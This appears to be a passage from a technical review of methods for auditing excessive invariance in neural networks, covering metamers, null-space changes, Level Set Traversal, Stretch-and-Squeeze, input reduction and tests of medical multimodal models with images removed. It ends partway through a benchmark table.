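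1. Run a natural image or sound through the network and record the activations $A$ at one stage.
2. Begin a new input as random noise, run it through the network and record its activations $A'$ at the same stage.
3. Compute the relative difference $\lVert A - A' \rVert / \lVert A \rVert$.
4. Change the input slightly in the direction that reduces this difference, leaving the network itself unchanged.
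5. Repeat for 24,000 steps.

The activations for a metamer and its original never match exactly, so Feather and colleagues kept a metamer only if it met two conditions. The similarity between the two sets of activations had to fall outside the range found among a million random pairs of training examples, on each of three measures, and the model had to give the metamer the same label as the original.

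The main vision experiments covered ten networks, five trained on the standard ImageNet collection and five on larger datasets. Feather and colleagues made metamers of 400 photographs from 16 everyday categories, such as dogs, chairs and airplanes. About 20 people took part in each experiment online. They saw a picture for 300 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise, and then chose one of 16 category icons. In an earlier laboratory test of the same task, people recognized about 89% of natural photographs, and the online participants did at least as well.

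Metamers from the early stages closely resembled the originals, and people recognized them. Recognition fell as the matched stage got deeper, and was close to chance (about 6% with 16 options) at the last stages. Many of the late-stage metamers looked like noise, and people's wrong answers showed no reliable pattern. The networks still classified these metamers as accurately as the original photographs.

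The result was the same for hearing. People listened to metamers of two-second speech clips, generated from two networks trained to recognize words, and chose which of 793 words came in the middle of each clip. Metamers from the networks' late stages sounded like noise, and people's recognition of them again dropped sharply.

Feather and colleagues then looked for a cause. Networks that learn without category labels had the same problem, so labelled training is not the cause. They also tested whether the problem came from a known shortcut in image networks, which is relying on texture more than shape. Networks trained on pictures with altered textures, which makes them rely more on shape, produced metamers that were just as hard to recognize.

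Adversarial training made the metamers more recognizable to people. Developers using this method repeatedly make the small changes to the training inputs that are most likely to cause an error, and train the network to give the original label anyway. Every adversarially trained vision network in the study had more recognizable metamers than its standard counterpart, while random changes of the same size brought no such benefit. For hearing, the gain was larger when the changes were made to the network's internal representation of sound frequencies than when they were made to the raw sound. Even so, people recognized the late-stage metamers less well than natural images and sounds in every case.

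The improvement doesn't seem to come from resistance to small perturbations itself. Among 25 adversarially trained vision networks, this resistance correlated only weakly with how recognizable the final-stage metamers were (0.31, not statistically significant). Two other networks resisted perturbations about equally well, but people found one's metamers much easier to recognize. An auditor therefore can't conclude from good results on perturbation tests that a model has little excessive invariance. Tramèr and colleagues found that training a model to resist small perturbations can even increase its excessive invariance.

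### Quirks of one network and invariances that many share

A network may ignore something because the task allows it, or because of an accident of its training. To separate the two, Feather and colleagues showed each network's metamers to the other networks. The others generally failed to recognize late-stage metamers from a standard ResNet-50, although they had learned similar tasks. They did better with metamers from adversarially trained networks. Across 219 stages of vision networks and 144 stages of hearing networks, people and other networks largely recognized the same metamers.

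Feather and colleagues conclude that many of these invariances are specific to one network. If so, a metamer built to satisfy several networks at once should be easier to recognize, because matching each network rules out some of the others' quirks. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*. They adjusted a picture for ten steps to match one network's activations, moved on to the next network, and continued in rotation for 40,000 steps. About 25 networks that were not used to build the metamers then classified them.

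Groups of convolutional networks, which process an image through small local filters, produced late-stage metamers that other networks could still recognize. Accuracy on these metamers averaged 42% across the classifying networks, compared with below 20% in most earlier experiments. Groups of transformers, which can relate distant parts of an image directly, did less well. Adversarially trained transformers produced natural-looking images that other networks often misclassified.

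Lukas and colleagues describe the metamers from convolutional networks as more human-like, but they ran no experiment with people. Their early-stage results also suggest caution about using networks to judge metamers. Early-stage metamers were visibly recognizable for every group, yet the networks' average accuracy on them was only 48%. They note that small changes in an image's statistics can mislead a network even when people still identify the content easily. A network may therefore fail to recognize a metamer because of its own unwanted sensitivity, even though the content is still plainly visible.

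In an audit of one model, group metamers are most useful for comparison with the model's own metamers. If the model's own metamers are unrecognizable but those of a group that includes it are recognizable, the problem is probably specific to that model. If both are unrecognizable, the networks may share the invariance. Group metamers cannot replace the model's own, because the extra networks filter out the faults the auditor wants to find.

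Metamers are harder to interpret when people cannot judge the input directly. Xu and colleagues studied graph neural networks, which classify items from their features and the links between them. An item might be a scientific paper, with its words as features and its citations as links. They tested six types of network on five datasets, keeping the links fixed and searching for new features that reproduced the first layer's activations. The new features had a cosine similarity of 2.3% to 46.3% with the originals, where 100% means they point in the same direction. Between 81.7% and 99.9% of the predicted labels stayed the same.

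Xu and colleagues interpret this as extreme and excessive invariance, but their results support a weaker conclusion. When the first layer's activations match and the links are fixed, the later layers receive the same information, so the labels should agree. The low similarity also results partly from having many more features than hidden units, as the $d - r$ formula implies. Increasing the number of hidden units from 16 to 64 reduced the measured invariance, as did adversarial training, shortcut connections between layers, and a different activation function.

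Neither figure shows that the correct answer changed, since nobody labelled the new features. Another experiment by Xu and colleagues suggests that the features still carried much of the relevant information. On PubMed, a dataset of medical papers, they retrained each type of network on metamers and tested it on the original data. Accuracy ranged from 71.1% to 78.4%, compared with 75.8% to 78.4% after training on the original features. The paper describes severe failures in this test, but the accuracies it reports do not show any.

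They also tried to build metamers for two of the network types by changing the links. The resulting links were almost identical to the originals by their measure, yet only about 80% of the labels matched. They suggest that such metamers do not exist for these networks, but a better search might find some.

### From a metamer to a fault

An unrecognizable metamer of a dog photo shows that the model can output "dog" without the evidence that people need. This is excessive invariance at that input, but it doesn't establish that the model is unreliable in ordinary use, where the input may never occur.

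The spheres illustrate the problem, since random sampling would practically never produce the points that fool the hand-written classifier. The digit network has the same difficulty. Jacobsen and colleagues acknowledge that their swapped images would follow the true distribution of the data only if class scores and ignored variables were independent:

$$P(z_s, z_n) = P(z_s)\,P(z_n).$$

In the digit network, the class scores and the ignored variables were strongly dependent. Both predicted the digit almost perfectly, so their predictions must have agreed on at least 99% of the test images. A picture with the class scores of a 3 and the ignored variables of a 7 is therefore very unusual.

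Jacobsen and colleagues reply with an experiment in which the same kind of invariance causes errors after a small, plausible change. They added a single pixel to each training digit, with its position indicating the correct label. Networks trained with the usual loss made no errors on the training data. When the pixel was missing but the digits were intact, ResNet misclassified 74% of them and the invertible network 57%. The alternative loss reduced the invertible network's error to 35%. The networks had become excessively invariant to the digit's shape because the pixel was enough to identify the digit. But the researchers planted this shortcut themselves and found its effect by removing the pixel, so the experiment doesn't show that metamers would have revealed it.

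Feather and colleagues instead wanted to test networks as models of human perception, so for them any mismatch counts, however unusual the input. They accept that training leaves many possible functions that agree on natural images and differ elsewhere, but reply that the differences are not inevitable, since changes to training and design reduced them. They also compared 26 vision networks and found almost no relation between how recognizable a network's metamers were and how well it classified distorted or stylized pictures (correlations of −0.16 and −0.17). Metamers evidently measure something that those tests miss, but an auditor also has little reason to expect a network with more recognizable metamers to make fewer errors on unusual photographs.

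The method of construction also affects what an auditor sees, because a pre-image contains a vast number of inputs and the search returns only one. Jacobsen and colleagues started the ResNet-152 search from another natural picture, which made the result likely to still look like that picture. Feather and colleagues started from noise to avoid favouring any category. However, the search changes the input only in ways that affect the model's response, so noise that doesn't affect the response can remain and hide what the search has added.

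Feather and colleagues tried different ways of running the search, and recognition remained poor. Closer matches did not give more recognizable metamers. Adding a preference for smooth pictures, which suppresses noise, made the metamers of a standard network easier to recognize, but less so than adversarial training did. The metamers of adversarially trained networks came from the same search, starting from the same kind of noise, so the procedure alone does not make a metamer unrecognizable.

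The search's starting point matters less for showing that a fault exists than for measuring its size. If a model ignored only information that people don't need for recognition, people would recognize all of its metamers wherever the search began, so one clear failure is enough to show that the model ignores more than that. But the search doesn't sample the pre-image evenly, and Feather and colleagues acknowledge that this could affect comparisons between models. A ranking of models by how recognizable their metamers are is therefore less secure than the finding that a particular model has unrecognizable ones. Stretch-and-Squeeze, a later method, explicitly searches for the largest change that leaves the response the same.

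Passing the recognition test is weak evidence about a model's invariances. Feather and colleagues point out that a model that copied its input would pass, because its only metamer would be the original. With a real classifier, people may recognize the sampled metamers but not others in the same pre-image. People also get credit for lucky guesses, because they must choose among 16 categories. If a network identified boats by the water around them, its metamers might preserve the water and lose the boat, and many people would still choose "boat".

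Testing whether other networks recognize a metamer has a similar weakness. Networks trained on the same photographs may all have learned to use the water, so their agreement does not rule out a shortcut. The test is more informative when other networks and people both fail to recognize the metamer, because that suggests the task does not require the invariance. An auditor can use other networks to screen thousands of metamers quickly, as Feather and colleagues suggest, but needs people to judge whether the evidence is gone.

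People also have metamers, but nobody can compute them by matching activations in a brain. *MAME* (Kamao, Ono and colleagues, 2026) measures them more directly. It starts with a natural image and alters it step by step along directions taken from a network's internal features. The participant sees the original and the altered version, then one of them again, and says which was repeated. The computer uses the answers to generate the next images and find how far it can alter the picture before the participant notices.

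People were less sensitive to changes based on the network's low-level features than to changes based on its high-level ones. Kamao and colleagues infer that the network matches human vision less well at the low level, whereas Feather and colleagues found the largest mismatch at late stages. The two results are compatible because Kamao and colleagues tested whether people could see a difference, while Feather and colleagues tested whether they could name the object. For an audit, the low-level result suggests unwanted sensitivity, since the network's features respond to differences that people overlook. The method is less suited to finding excessive invariance because it explores only directions that appear in the network's activations, which exclude any change the network ignores completely.

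## Searching for the largest change that the output ignores

To find how far a model's invariance extends, an auditor can look for the input that differs most from the original while the output stays the same. A metamer search that starts from noise doesn't show this, because it stops once the responses match. For a single linear layer, algebra gives every input that leaves the output unchanged. For a whole network, the auditor has to change the input in small steps or try many candidates.

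### Changes that a linear layer cannot register

Suppose a model's score is $2a + b$. Raising $a$ by 1 adds 2 to the score, and lowering $b$ by 2 subtracts 2, so the two changes cancel. They cancel from any starting point and at any scale, so raising $a$ by 1,000 and lowering $b$ by 2,000 also leaves the score the same.

In general, a linear layer multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix $A$. Adding a change $\delta$ gives $A(x + \delta) = Ax + A\delta$, so the output stays the same exactly when $A\delta = 0$. The changes that satisfy this equation form the null space of $A$. If the layer takes $n$ numbers as input, then

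$$\text{dimension of the null space} = n - \text{rank}(A),$$

where the rank is the number of independent outputs. The example has two inputs and one output, so its null space has one dimension and consists of the multiples of $(1, -2)$.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Contrasting Adversarial Perturbations*, tested this on a ResNet-50 that classified small photographs. They made null-space changes up to 32 times larger, and the average error in the network's output stayed below $10^{-14}$, which is no more than rounding error. Later layers can't respond to a change that has no effect on the first layer's output. Over the same range, the error from random noise grew from 0.12 to 5.0.

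Many image networks have no such null space at the first layer. A standard ResNet-50 takes in 150,528 numbers and its first layer outputs 802,816, so normally every change to the input changes that layer's output. When Chen and colleagues varied the spacing of the first layer's filters, a null space appeared only if the layer had fewer outputs than inputs.

Later layers add more invariances, many of which depend on the input. Networks often follow a linear layer with a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. In the example, $a = 1$ and $b = -5$ give a score of −3, which the ReLU turns into 0. Raising $a$ to 2 gives −1, which also becomes 0. If $b$ were 1 instead, the same change would raise the output from 3 to 5. Max pooling passes on only the largest number in each patch, so changes to the others have no effect as long as they stay below the largest.

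An auditor therefore has to distinguish changes that leave a model's output unchanged at every input from those that do so at one input. In *What Your Model Threw Away and Why You'll Want It Back*, Bradshaw (2026) calls the first set the stabilizer and the second the null fiber. The example above shows that the two sets can differ, although Bradshaw describes them as identical for ReLU networks.

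Bradshaw also proves that null fibers are usually large. If an input can change in $k$ independent ways and a smooth model outputs one number, the changes that leave the output the same at a typical input form a set of dimension at least $k - 1$. A molecule can rotate in three independent ways, so a model that predicts one of its properties will give the same prediction across a two-dimensional family of rotations, even if no rotation preserves the prediction for every molecule. Finding one of these rotations takes roughly ten runs of the model. A model can therefore pass a pair test on a single input by coincidence.

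### Moving towards an unrelated image

In the linear example, the score rises fastest along its gradient, $(2, 1)$, and changes perpendicular to the gradient have no effect. A network's gradient varies from one input to the next, so a perpendicular step preserves the output only approximately, and only if the step is small. Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023) used such steps to build a search called Level Set Traversal in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*.

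The search starts from a source image, such as a goose, and moves towards a target image $x_t$ from another class, such as a Scottish terrier. Let $x$ be the current image, $\Delta x = x_t - x$ the remaining difference, and $g$ the gradient of the network's loss for the label "goose". Each step is

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \eta\left(\Delta x - \frac{g \cdot \Delta x}{\lVert g \rVert^2}\, g\right) + r.$$

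The bracket removes the part of the difference that lies along the gradient, and $\eta = 0.01$ keeps the step small. The correction $r$ changes each pixel value by at most 0.002, on a scale from 0 to 1, in a direction that restores confidence in "goose". The search runs for 400 steps but stops early if confidence falls more than 0.2 below its starting value.

For the score $2a + b$, suppose the source is $(0, 0)$ and the target is $(5, 0)$. The difference is $(5, 0)$ and the gradient is $(2, 1)$, so the part of the difference along the gradient is $\frac{10}{5}(2, 1) = (4, 2)$. Removing this part leaves $(1, -2)$, the null-space change from before. With two inputs, the search ends well short of the target. But a photograph has 150,528 values, and if the difference between two photographs is unrelated to the gradient, the removed part is typically only about 0.3% of the difference's length.

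Balasubramanian and colleagues moved each of about 1,000 ImageNet photographs towards five targets from other classes. They then measured confidence in the source class along the straight line from each source to each of its final images, and across triangles with the source and two of its final images as corners. DeiT-S is a transformer. The last column gives the typical difference per pixel value between the final image and the target.

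| Network | Confidence on the source | Average along lines | Average over triangles | Difference from target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.56 | 0.008 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.029 |
| DeiT-S | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.011 |
| DeiT-S, adversarially trained | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.046 |

For the standard ResNet-50, the final image differs from the terrier photograph by about 2 brightness levels out of 255. The network still labels it "goose", and its confidence in that label stays high along almost the whole straight line back to the goose photograph. Because this happens for arbitrary targets, Balasubramanian and colleagues describe the "goose" region as a star with a very large number of arms.

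Each final image shows unwanted sensitivity when compared with the terrier photograph and excessive invariance when compared with the goose. Standard adversarial attacks produce such images too, but Level Set Traversal also finds the path connecting each one to the goose. When Balasubramanian and colleagues used standard attacks to push one image into another image's class, confidence in that class dropped to nearly zero on the straight line between the attacked image and the other image.

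The path depends heavily on the correction $r$, which is a small adversarial step. Without it, the final images differed from their targets by 0.093 on average, about twelve times as much as with it. A correction a tenth of the usual size was enough to remove the extra difference. The network's sensitivity to small, carefully chosen changes therefore helps keep its output at "goose" while everything visible in the image changes.

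Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude that adversarial training makes excessive invariance worse, because the adversarially trained ResNet-50 had higher confidence over the triangles than the standard one. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the adversarially trained network's final images stopped farther from their targets, and confidence is easier to maintain over a shorter distance. But distance doesn't seem to explain the whole gap. On a smaller set of images, stopping the standard network's search after 200 steps left its images 0.052 from their targets, farther than the adversarially trained network's, and its average confidence over the triangles was still only 0.70, against 0.83 for the adversarially trained network. The DeiT-S results are less clear, because adversarial training lowered that model's confidence on the source images too.

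They offer a linear analogy for why reducing one fault might increase the other. For a matrix $A$, an input change of length 1 moves the output by at most the largest singular value, $\sigma_{\max}$, and at least the smallest, $\sigma_{\min}$. If the ratio $\sigma_{\max}/\sigma_{\min}$ stays large, reducing $\sigma_{\max}$ to about 1 to limit sensitivity forces $\sigma_{\min}$ close to 0, so the model nearly ignores changes in some direction. However, the analogy doesn't show that training must keep the ratio large.

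### Stretching one stage while holding one output

Level Set Traversal needs a target and the network's gradients. Stretch-and-Squeeze, which Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, developed partly for experiments on the brain, needs neither. It has two objectives. Let $x_0$ be a reference image, $a_k(x)$ the activations at a chosen stage $k$, and $u(x)$ the activation of one output unit, such as the unit for "cup". The search tries to

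$$\text{maximize } \lVert a_k(x) - a_k(x_0) \rVert \quad \text{and} \quad \text{minimize } |u(x) - u(x_0)|.$$

The chosen stage can be the pixels themselves or a layer inside the network. The search then works as follows.

1. An image generator, which learned from natural pictures, turns 50 lists of 4,096 numbers into 50 images.
2. The network processes the images, and the program records both quantities for each.
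3. The program ranks the images. One image beats another if it is at least as good on both objectives and better on one. Where neither beats the other, the program prefers the one whose unit activation is closer to the reference.
4. An evolutionary algorithm called CMA-ES uses the best 30% to propose 50 new lists.
5. The cycle repeats for up to 500 rounds, which takes about two minutes.

Both objectives are necessary. When Tausani and colleagues maximized only pixel distance, the images changed but no longer excited the unit. Matching only the unit's activation produced images that excited it but stayed close to the reference.

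The main test used 77 output units of an adversarially trained ResNet-50, with ten runs per unit. The reference was a synthetic image designed to maximize the unit's activation. Stretching the pixels produced images at an average distance of 271 from the reference, compared with about 143 between two ImageNet photographs of the same category. The unit's activation fell by 34% on average. Rotating, shifting or rescaling the reference changed the pixels less, but the strongest of these changes reduced the activation much more.

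A 34% drop is not strict invariance. Tausani and colleagues point out that most of the final images still excited the unit more than 99.9% of natural photographs did, because the reference image was so extreme. But 63% of the pixel-stretching runs reached the 500-round limit before meeting their target, which was for nearly all candidates to excite the unit at least as much as the most effective photograph. The search also fixes only one class score, so another class's score could overtake it and change the label. An auditor who cares about the label has to check it separately.

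The kind of change depended on the stage:

- **Pixels:** mainly brightness and contrast, and sometimes size.
- **A middle layer:** mainly texture and colour.
- **A deep layer:** more abstract changes, such as a different viewpoint or several copies of the object.

These descriptions are approximate, but the groups of images differ. A simple classifier could identify which of the three stages had produced an image more than 80% of the time for the adversarially trained network, and almost always for a standard one.

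Tausani and colleagues then asked 25 people to identify images from both networks, this time using photographs from 12 categories as references. Each image appeared for 50 milliseconds, followed by visual noise, and participants chose one of the 12 categories. At every stage, they recognized the adversarially trained network's images more easily. But the trends with depth ran in opposite directions. For the adversarially trained network, pixel stretching gave the most recognizable images and deep-layer stretching the least. For the standard network, deep-layer stretching gave the most recognizable images, with no significant difference between the other two stages. (One entry in the paper's statistical table has the opposite sign, but the other comparisons imply that this is a misprint.)

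The synthetic images that excite a unit most would not have revealed this problem. People recognized the ones from the adversarially trained network about as well as real photographs, which suggests that the network agrees closely with human vision. The stretched images show that this agreement weakens for changes to the network's more abstract features.

The finding doesn't cover every form of adversarial training. The network in this test was trained to resist changes with a limited total size across all pixels. Tausani and colleagues also stretched a network trained to resist changes with a limit on each pixel. Other networks trained the same way recognized the resulting images just as well, or better, when the stretching was deeper. The researchers did not test these images on people.

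### Why the method affects the verdict

These results seem at first to conflict with those from metamers, which became harder to recognize at deeper layers of a standard network. Tausani and colleagues made metamers and stretched images from the same 120 photographs and had six other adversarially trained networks classify them. The table gives the percentage they classified correctly; guessing would score about 8%.

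| Images | Network that produced them | Pixels | Middle layer | Deep layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metamers | Standard | 98.9 | 88.3 | 12.1 |
| Metamers | Adversarially trained | 98.9 | 98.5 | 99.0 |
| Stretched images | Standard | 22.4 | 25.6 | 63.6 |
| Stretched images | Adversarially trained | 93.6 | 85.7 | 88.8 |

The trends differ because the two methods use the deep layer in opposite ways. A deep-layer metamer matches the original at that layer, so it can differ only in what the network has discarded by then. A deep-layer stretched image differs from the original as much as possible at that layer, so it shows what the network still represents there and discards only in its final stages.

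The closest counterpart to a deep-layer metamer is therefore an image made by stretching the pixels, because both show what most or all of the network discards. Compared this way, the methods give largely similar results. The standard network does badly on both (12% and 22%), and the adversarially trained network does well on both (99% and 94%). Stretching deep layers also gives information about the final stages that metamers at those layers cannot.

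The generator favours natural-looking pictures, while the metamer search can leave noise in the image. The standard network's deep-layer metamers matched their originals poorly. Their average distance at that layer was 357, only slightly less than the 385 between two photographs of the same category, although Tausani and colleagues describe the metamers as far closer. This poor match may explain part of the 12% figure. But Feather and colleagues, who rejected metamers that failed a strict matching test, also found that people recognized late-stage metamers at close to chance.

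Searches that match the same layer can still lead to different conclusions. In *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2021) also start from noise and match a photograph's activations at one layer, but their search can include a term $R$ that favors some matching images over others. They asked people whether the result of a search without this term ($R = 0$) looked more like the photograph or the starting noise. People chose the photograph 99.5% of the time for an adversarially trained ResNet-50, but 5.3% of the time for a standard one.

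When $R$ favoured smooth, natural-looking images, some of the photograph's colours and patterns appeared even in the standard network's results. When $R$ rewarded visual difference from the photograph, both networks' results looked nothing like it. The choice of $R$ can therefore make the same adversarially trained network appear to agree closely with human vision or hardly at all.

Nanda and colleagues recommend using no preference when comparing models, because rewarding difference makes every model look bad. An auditor of a single model may still want to reward difference, since that search is the most likely to expose a fault. The search relied on LPIPS, an automatic measure of visual similarity, instead of human judgement. For one network in the survey, people chose the photograph 99.5% of the time, but using LPIPS selected it only 54% of the time, so an auditor should have people confirm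 what the search finds.

### Checks before calling an invariance a shortcut

A search for large changes that the output ignores will find them in almost any model, and many will be harmless. A cup in dim light or from another angle is still a cup, so a model should ignore those changes. Before calling an ignored change a fault, the auditor needs the oracle to confirm that the correct answer has changed or that the evidence for it is gone. Pixel distance is not enough to decide this, because darkening a photograph can change its pixel values more than replacing the object would.

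The effect must also appear on natural inputs. The altered terrier passes the oracle check, since a person would call it a dog and the network classifies it as a goose, but it shows a weakness to carefully chosen pixel changes. If the network used terriers as a sign of geese, it would also classify ordinary terrier photographs as geese, and a standard accuracy test would expose the error.

Suppose, though, that stretched images for the "goldfish" unit repeatedly lose the fish but keep an orange patch on green water. This suggests a shortcut, which the auditor can test with photographs of orange leaves floating on ponds, or with counterfactual edits that remove the fish and keep the colours. If the network often classifies these images as goldfish, the search has found a shortcut that could cause errors in use. If it rarely does, the stretched images probably depend on some finer pattern that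 ordinary photographs don't contain.

Finally, the result should recur when the auditor repeats the search. Different random starts in Stretch-and-Squeeze lead to quite different images, so the auditor should look for what the images have in common. An orange patch in all ten runs for "goldfish" is more worth investigating than one in a single run. If the patch also appears in images for "grand piano", it probably comes from the generator. The auditor should also try a different method, because Nanda and colleagues found that the starting image had little effect on their results but the choice of $R$ had a large one.

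As with metamers, repeating the search on other networks helps to show whether an invariance is specific to one network. Null-space changes usually are, because they depend on the network's exact weights. Chen and colleagues found that null-space changes from one network tend to alter another network's output. If a search reveals a shortcut that only one network uses, it is still a fault in that network.

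## Taking away the evidence and seeing whether the answer stays

An auditor can also delete the information that a question depends on and run the model again. If the question is about a photograph and the photograph has been removed, the right response is to point out that it's missing. A model that repeats its earlier answer with the same confidence shows the most obvious kind of excessive invariance. The oracle's task is simpler here, since it only has to confirm that the remaining input doesn't support an answer.

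### Deleting words

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, shortened texts by a method called input reduction. It scores each word by how much the model's confidence falls without it. If $f(y \mid x)$ is the probability of the original answer $y$ for the text $x$, and $x_{-i}$ is the text without its $i$-th word, that word's importance is

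$$g(x_i \mid x) = f(y \mid x) - f(y \mid x_{-i}).$$

The method then works as follows.

1. Estimate the importance of every remaining word.
2. Delete the least important one.
3. Run the model again, and repeat until any further deletion would change the answer.

To find the shortest possible versions, Feng and colleagues also tried deleting other low-importance words at each step. One of their models correctly answered the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" from a paragraph. When reduction cut the question to the single word "did", the model still answered correctly, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

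They tested one model on each of three tasks. In the third, SNLI, the model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). For each task, one group of people answered 200 original examples and another group answered the reduced versions.

| Task | Part shortened | Average words left | Human score, original | Human score, reduced |
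|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD) | Question | 2.3 | 80.6 | 31.7 |
| Questions about images (VQA) | Question | 2.3 | 76.1 | 40.6 |
| SNLI, entailment | Hypothesis | 1.5 | 76.4 | 27.7 |
| SNLI, neutral | Hypothesis | 1.5 | 55.4 | 52.7 |
| SNLI, contradiction | Hypothesis | 1.5 | 76.2 | 60.6 |

The model's answer always survives, because the procedure stops before it changes. The informative figures are how few words remain and how badly people do with them. In the first three rows, people clearly lost the evidence. The last two rows are harder to interpret, because someone who can't make sense of a fragment may avoid choosing "entailment", which would keep the other two scores up whether or not any evidence was left.

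### Deleting pixels

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, did the same with pictures. They looked for a sufficient input subset, a minimal set of pixels $S$ for which

$$f_c(x_S) \ge \tau,$$

where $f_c$ is the model's confidence in class $c$, $\tau$ is a chosen threshold, and $x_S$ is the image with every pixel outside $S$ replaced by the dataset's average value. The search repeatedly masks the pixel whose loss lowers confidence least, so the pixels that survive longest are the ones that matter most to the model. For large images, a faster version uses gradients to mask many pixels at once.

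On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, networks needed on average less than 5% of an image, or about 50 of its 1,024 pixels, to reach 99% confidence. On ImageNet, the Inception v3 network needed about 9% of the image for 90% confidence. In a picture of a pizza, the remaining pixels were mostly on the plate and the table, and in pictures of street signs they were in the sky.

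When four people saw CIFAR-10 images with only 5% of the pixels left, they named the right class 19.2% of the time. Guessing would give 10%, and people score about 94% on whole images.

A subset of pixels may be enough to produce a model's answer without being what the model used on the whole image. Carter and colleagues' two search methods found sufficient subsets in different places in the same CIFAR-10 photographs, so an auditor shouldn't assume that one subset shows which parts of an image the model relies on.

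### The objection from unfamiliar inputs

A photograph with 95% of its pixels blanked out is unlike anything in the training data, and so is a question that consists of the word "did". A network's output on such inputs may be arbitrary and reveal nothing about how it handles normal ones.

Feng and colleagues accept part of this, attributing their results to overconfidence, since nobody had trained the models to be unsure about nonsense. When they fine-tuned the models to be uncertain on reduced inputs, the shortest reading-comprehension questions that kept the model's answer grew from an average of 2.3 words to 5.0, while accuracy on normal questions stayed about the same (77.4% before, 78.0% after). So the models didn't need their confidence on fragments to do well on whole questions, which counts against calling the fragment "did" a shortcut. But some of the problem appears while the input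 is still close to normal. One question asked where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl, and the paragraph described two teams. Reduction removed "Broncos" first, which left no way to tell which team the question meant, yet the model's confidence hardly changed.

Carter and colleagues ran several controls on the pixel results. The figures below are for ResNet18, one of their three types of network.

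| Network trained on | Tested on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole images | Whole images | 95.2% |
| Whole images | The 5% of pixels chosen by the search | 94.8% |
| Whole images | A random 5% of pixels | 10.1% |
| The 5% chosen by the search | The 5% chosen by the search | 95.0% |
| A random 5% | A random 5% | 51.3% |

The third row shows that networks don't generally recognize sparse images, so the search must be finding something particular, though it may be specific to one network. Another ResNet18, trained the same way from a different random start, correctly classified only 25.8% of the subsets found for the first.

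The fourth row answers the objection, because sparse images are not unusual inputs for a network trained on them. Carter and colleagues conclude that the surviving pixels carry real statistical patterns in the dataset, which is probably too strong. The first network selected the pixels that best supported its own answer, so the choice of pixels can reveal that answer, and a new network could learn to use it. Random selection can't reveal the answer this way. The 51.3% in the last row is therefore the safer estimate of how much 50 scattered pixels reveal about the class, and it is still five times what guessing would give.

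Carter and colleagues also found that images a network misclassified had smaller sufficient subsets than images it classified correctly. The network was less confident about the misclassified images, so it should have needed more pixels to reach the threshold. This result is hard to explain if the subsets are only an artefact of masking.

### A shortcut in the data or in the model

If a network retrained on inputs without the crucial evidence still does well, the dataset permits a shortcut. A normally trained model may not take that shortcut, and the only way to find out is to test that model.

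Research on natural language inference, the task SNLI represents, made the first kind of experiment common. The model in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) was not given the premise, although the relation between two sentences ought to depend on both. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) explains why such a model can succeed. Crowd workers wrote each hypothesis to fit a requested relation and fell into habits. Given a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men, one neutral hypothesis added a purpose (she wants to provide for her family), and a contradiction used the word "not". A simple classifier performed well using only the words and word pairs in the hypothesis.

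Researchers can test how far a normal model relies on such habits by splitting the test set into easy examples, which a hypothesis-only model gets right, and hard ones, which it gets wrong. *HypoNLI* (2020) treats the normal model's gap in accuracy between the two sets as a measure of that reliance. If a hypothesis-only model did no better than guessing, that would rule out only shortcuts that use the hypothesis alone. The dataset could still contain shortcuts that use both sentences, such as counting the words they share.

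In a recent experiment of the first kind, *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) trained a small text-only language model on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On held-out questions, the model beat every frontier model in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. This shows that a model can guess many of the answers from the wording of the questions. We can learn little about radiology from the result, because the radiologists presumably hadn't studied the benchmark's questions first.

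### Questions about a missing image

The second kind of experiment withholds the image from a finished model. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Illusion of Readiness* with medical questions from the journals NEJM and JAMA. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on NEJM and from 86.6% to 82.9% on JAMA. Answering correctly without the image isn't necessarily a fault, because many of the questions describe the patient in enough detail to suggest a diagnosis. Clinicians who reviewed the benchmarks judged that the text alone was enough to answer most of the JAMA questions.

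Gu and colleagues therefore selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. Each had five options, so guessing would give 20% accuracy.

| Model | Without image | With image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.7% | 66.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 67.4% |
| OpenAI o3 | 37.7% | 61.7% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 33.7% | 58.9% |
| GPT-4o | 3.4% | 46.3% |

Without images, GPT-5 answered 66 questions correctly, far too many to be luck, since guessing would have gotten about 35 right. GPT-4o usually refused to answer, which was the right thing to do, but refusing gave it the lowest score, so ranking the models by accuracy alone would put it last.

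GPT-5 seems to have got part of the answer from the options. When Gu and colleagues replaced all four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, its score without the image fell to 20%, the level of chance, while its score with the image rose to 90.9%. If the question text had pointed to the diagnosis, irrelevant alternatives should have made the correct option easier to find. The model may have picked the option that best fitted the other four, or it may have memorized the published question.

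These figures also show that GPT-5 used the images. It got 116 questions right with them and 66 without, so adding the image must have turned a wrong answer or a refusal into a right answer on at least 50 questions.

Asadi and colleagues tested four frontier models on six benchmarks and report that the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy without images. The percentages below are calculated from the paper's counts for three of the models. Each cell gives accuracy without the image, then with it.

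| Benchmark | Chance | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 20% | 43.8 / 61.5 | 44.9 / 63.5 | 32.1 / 68.8 |
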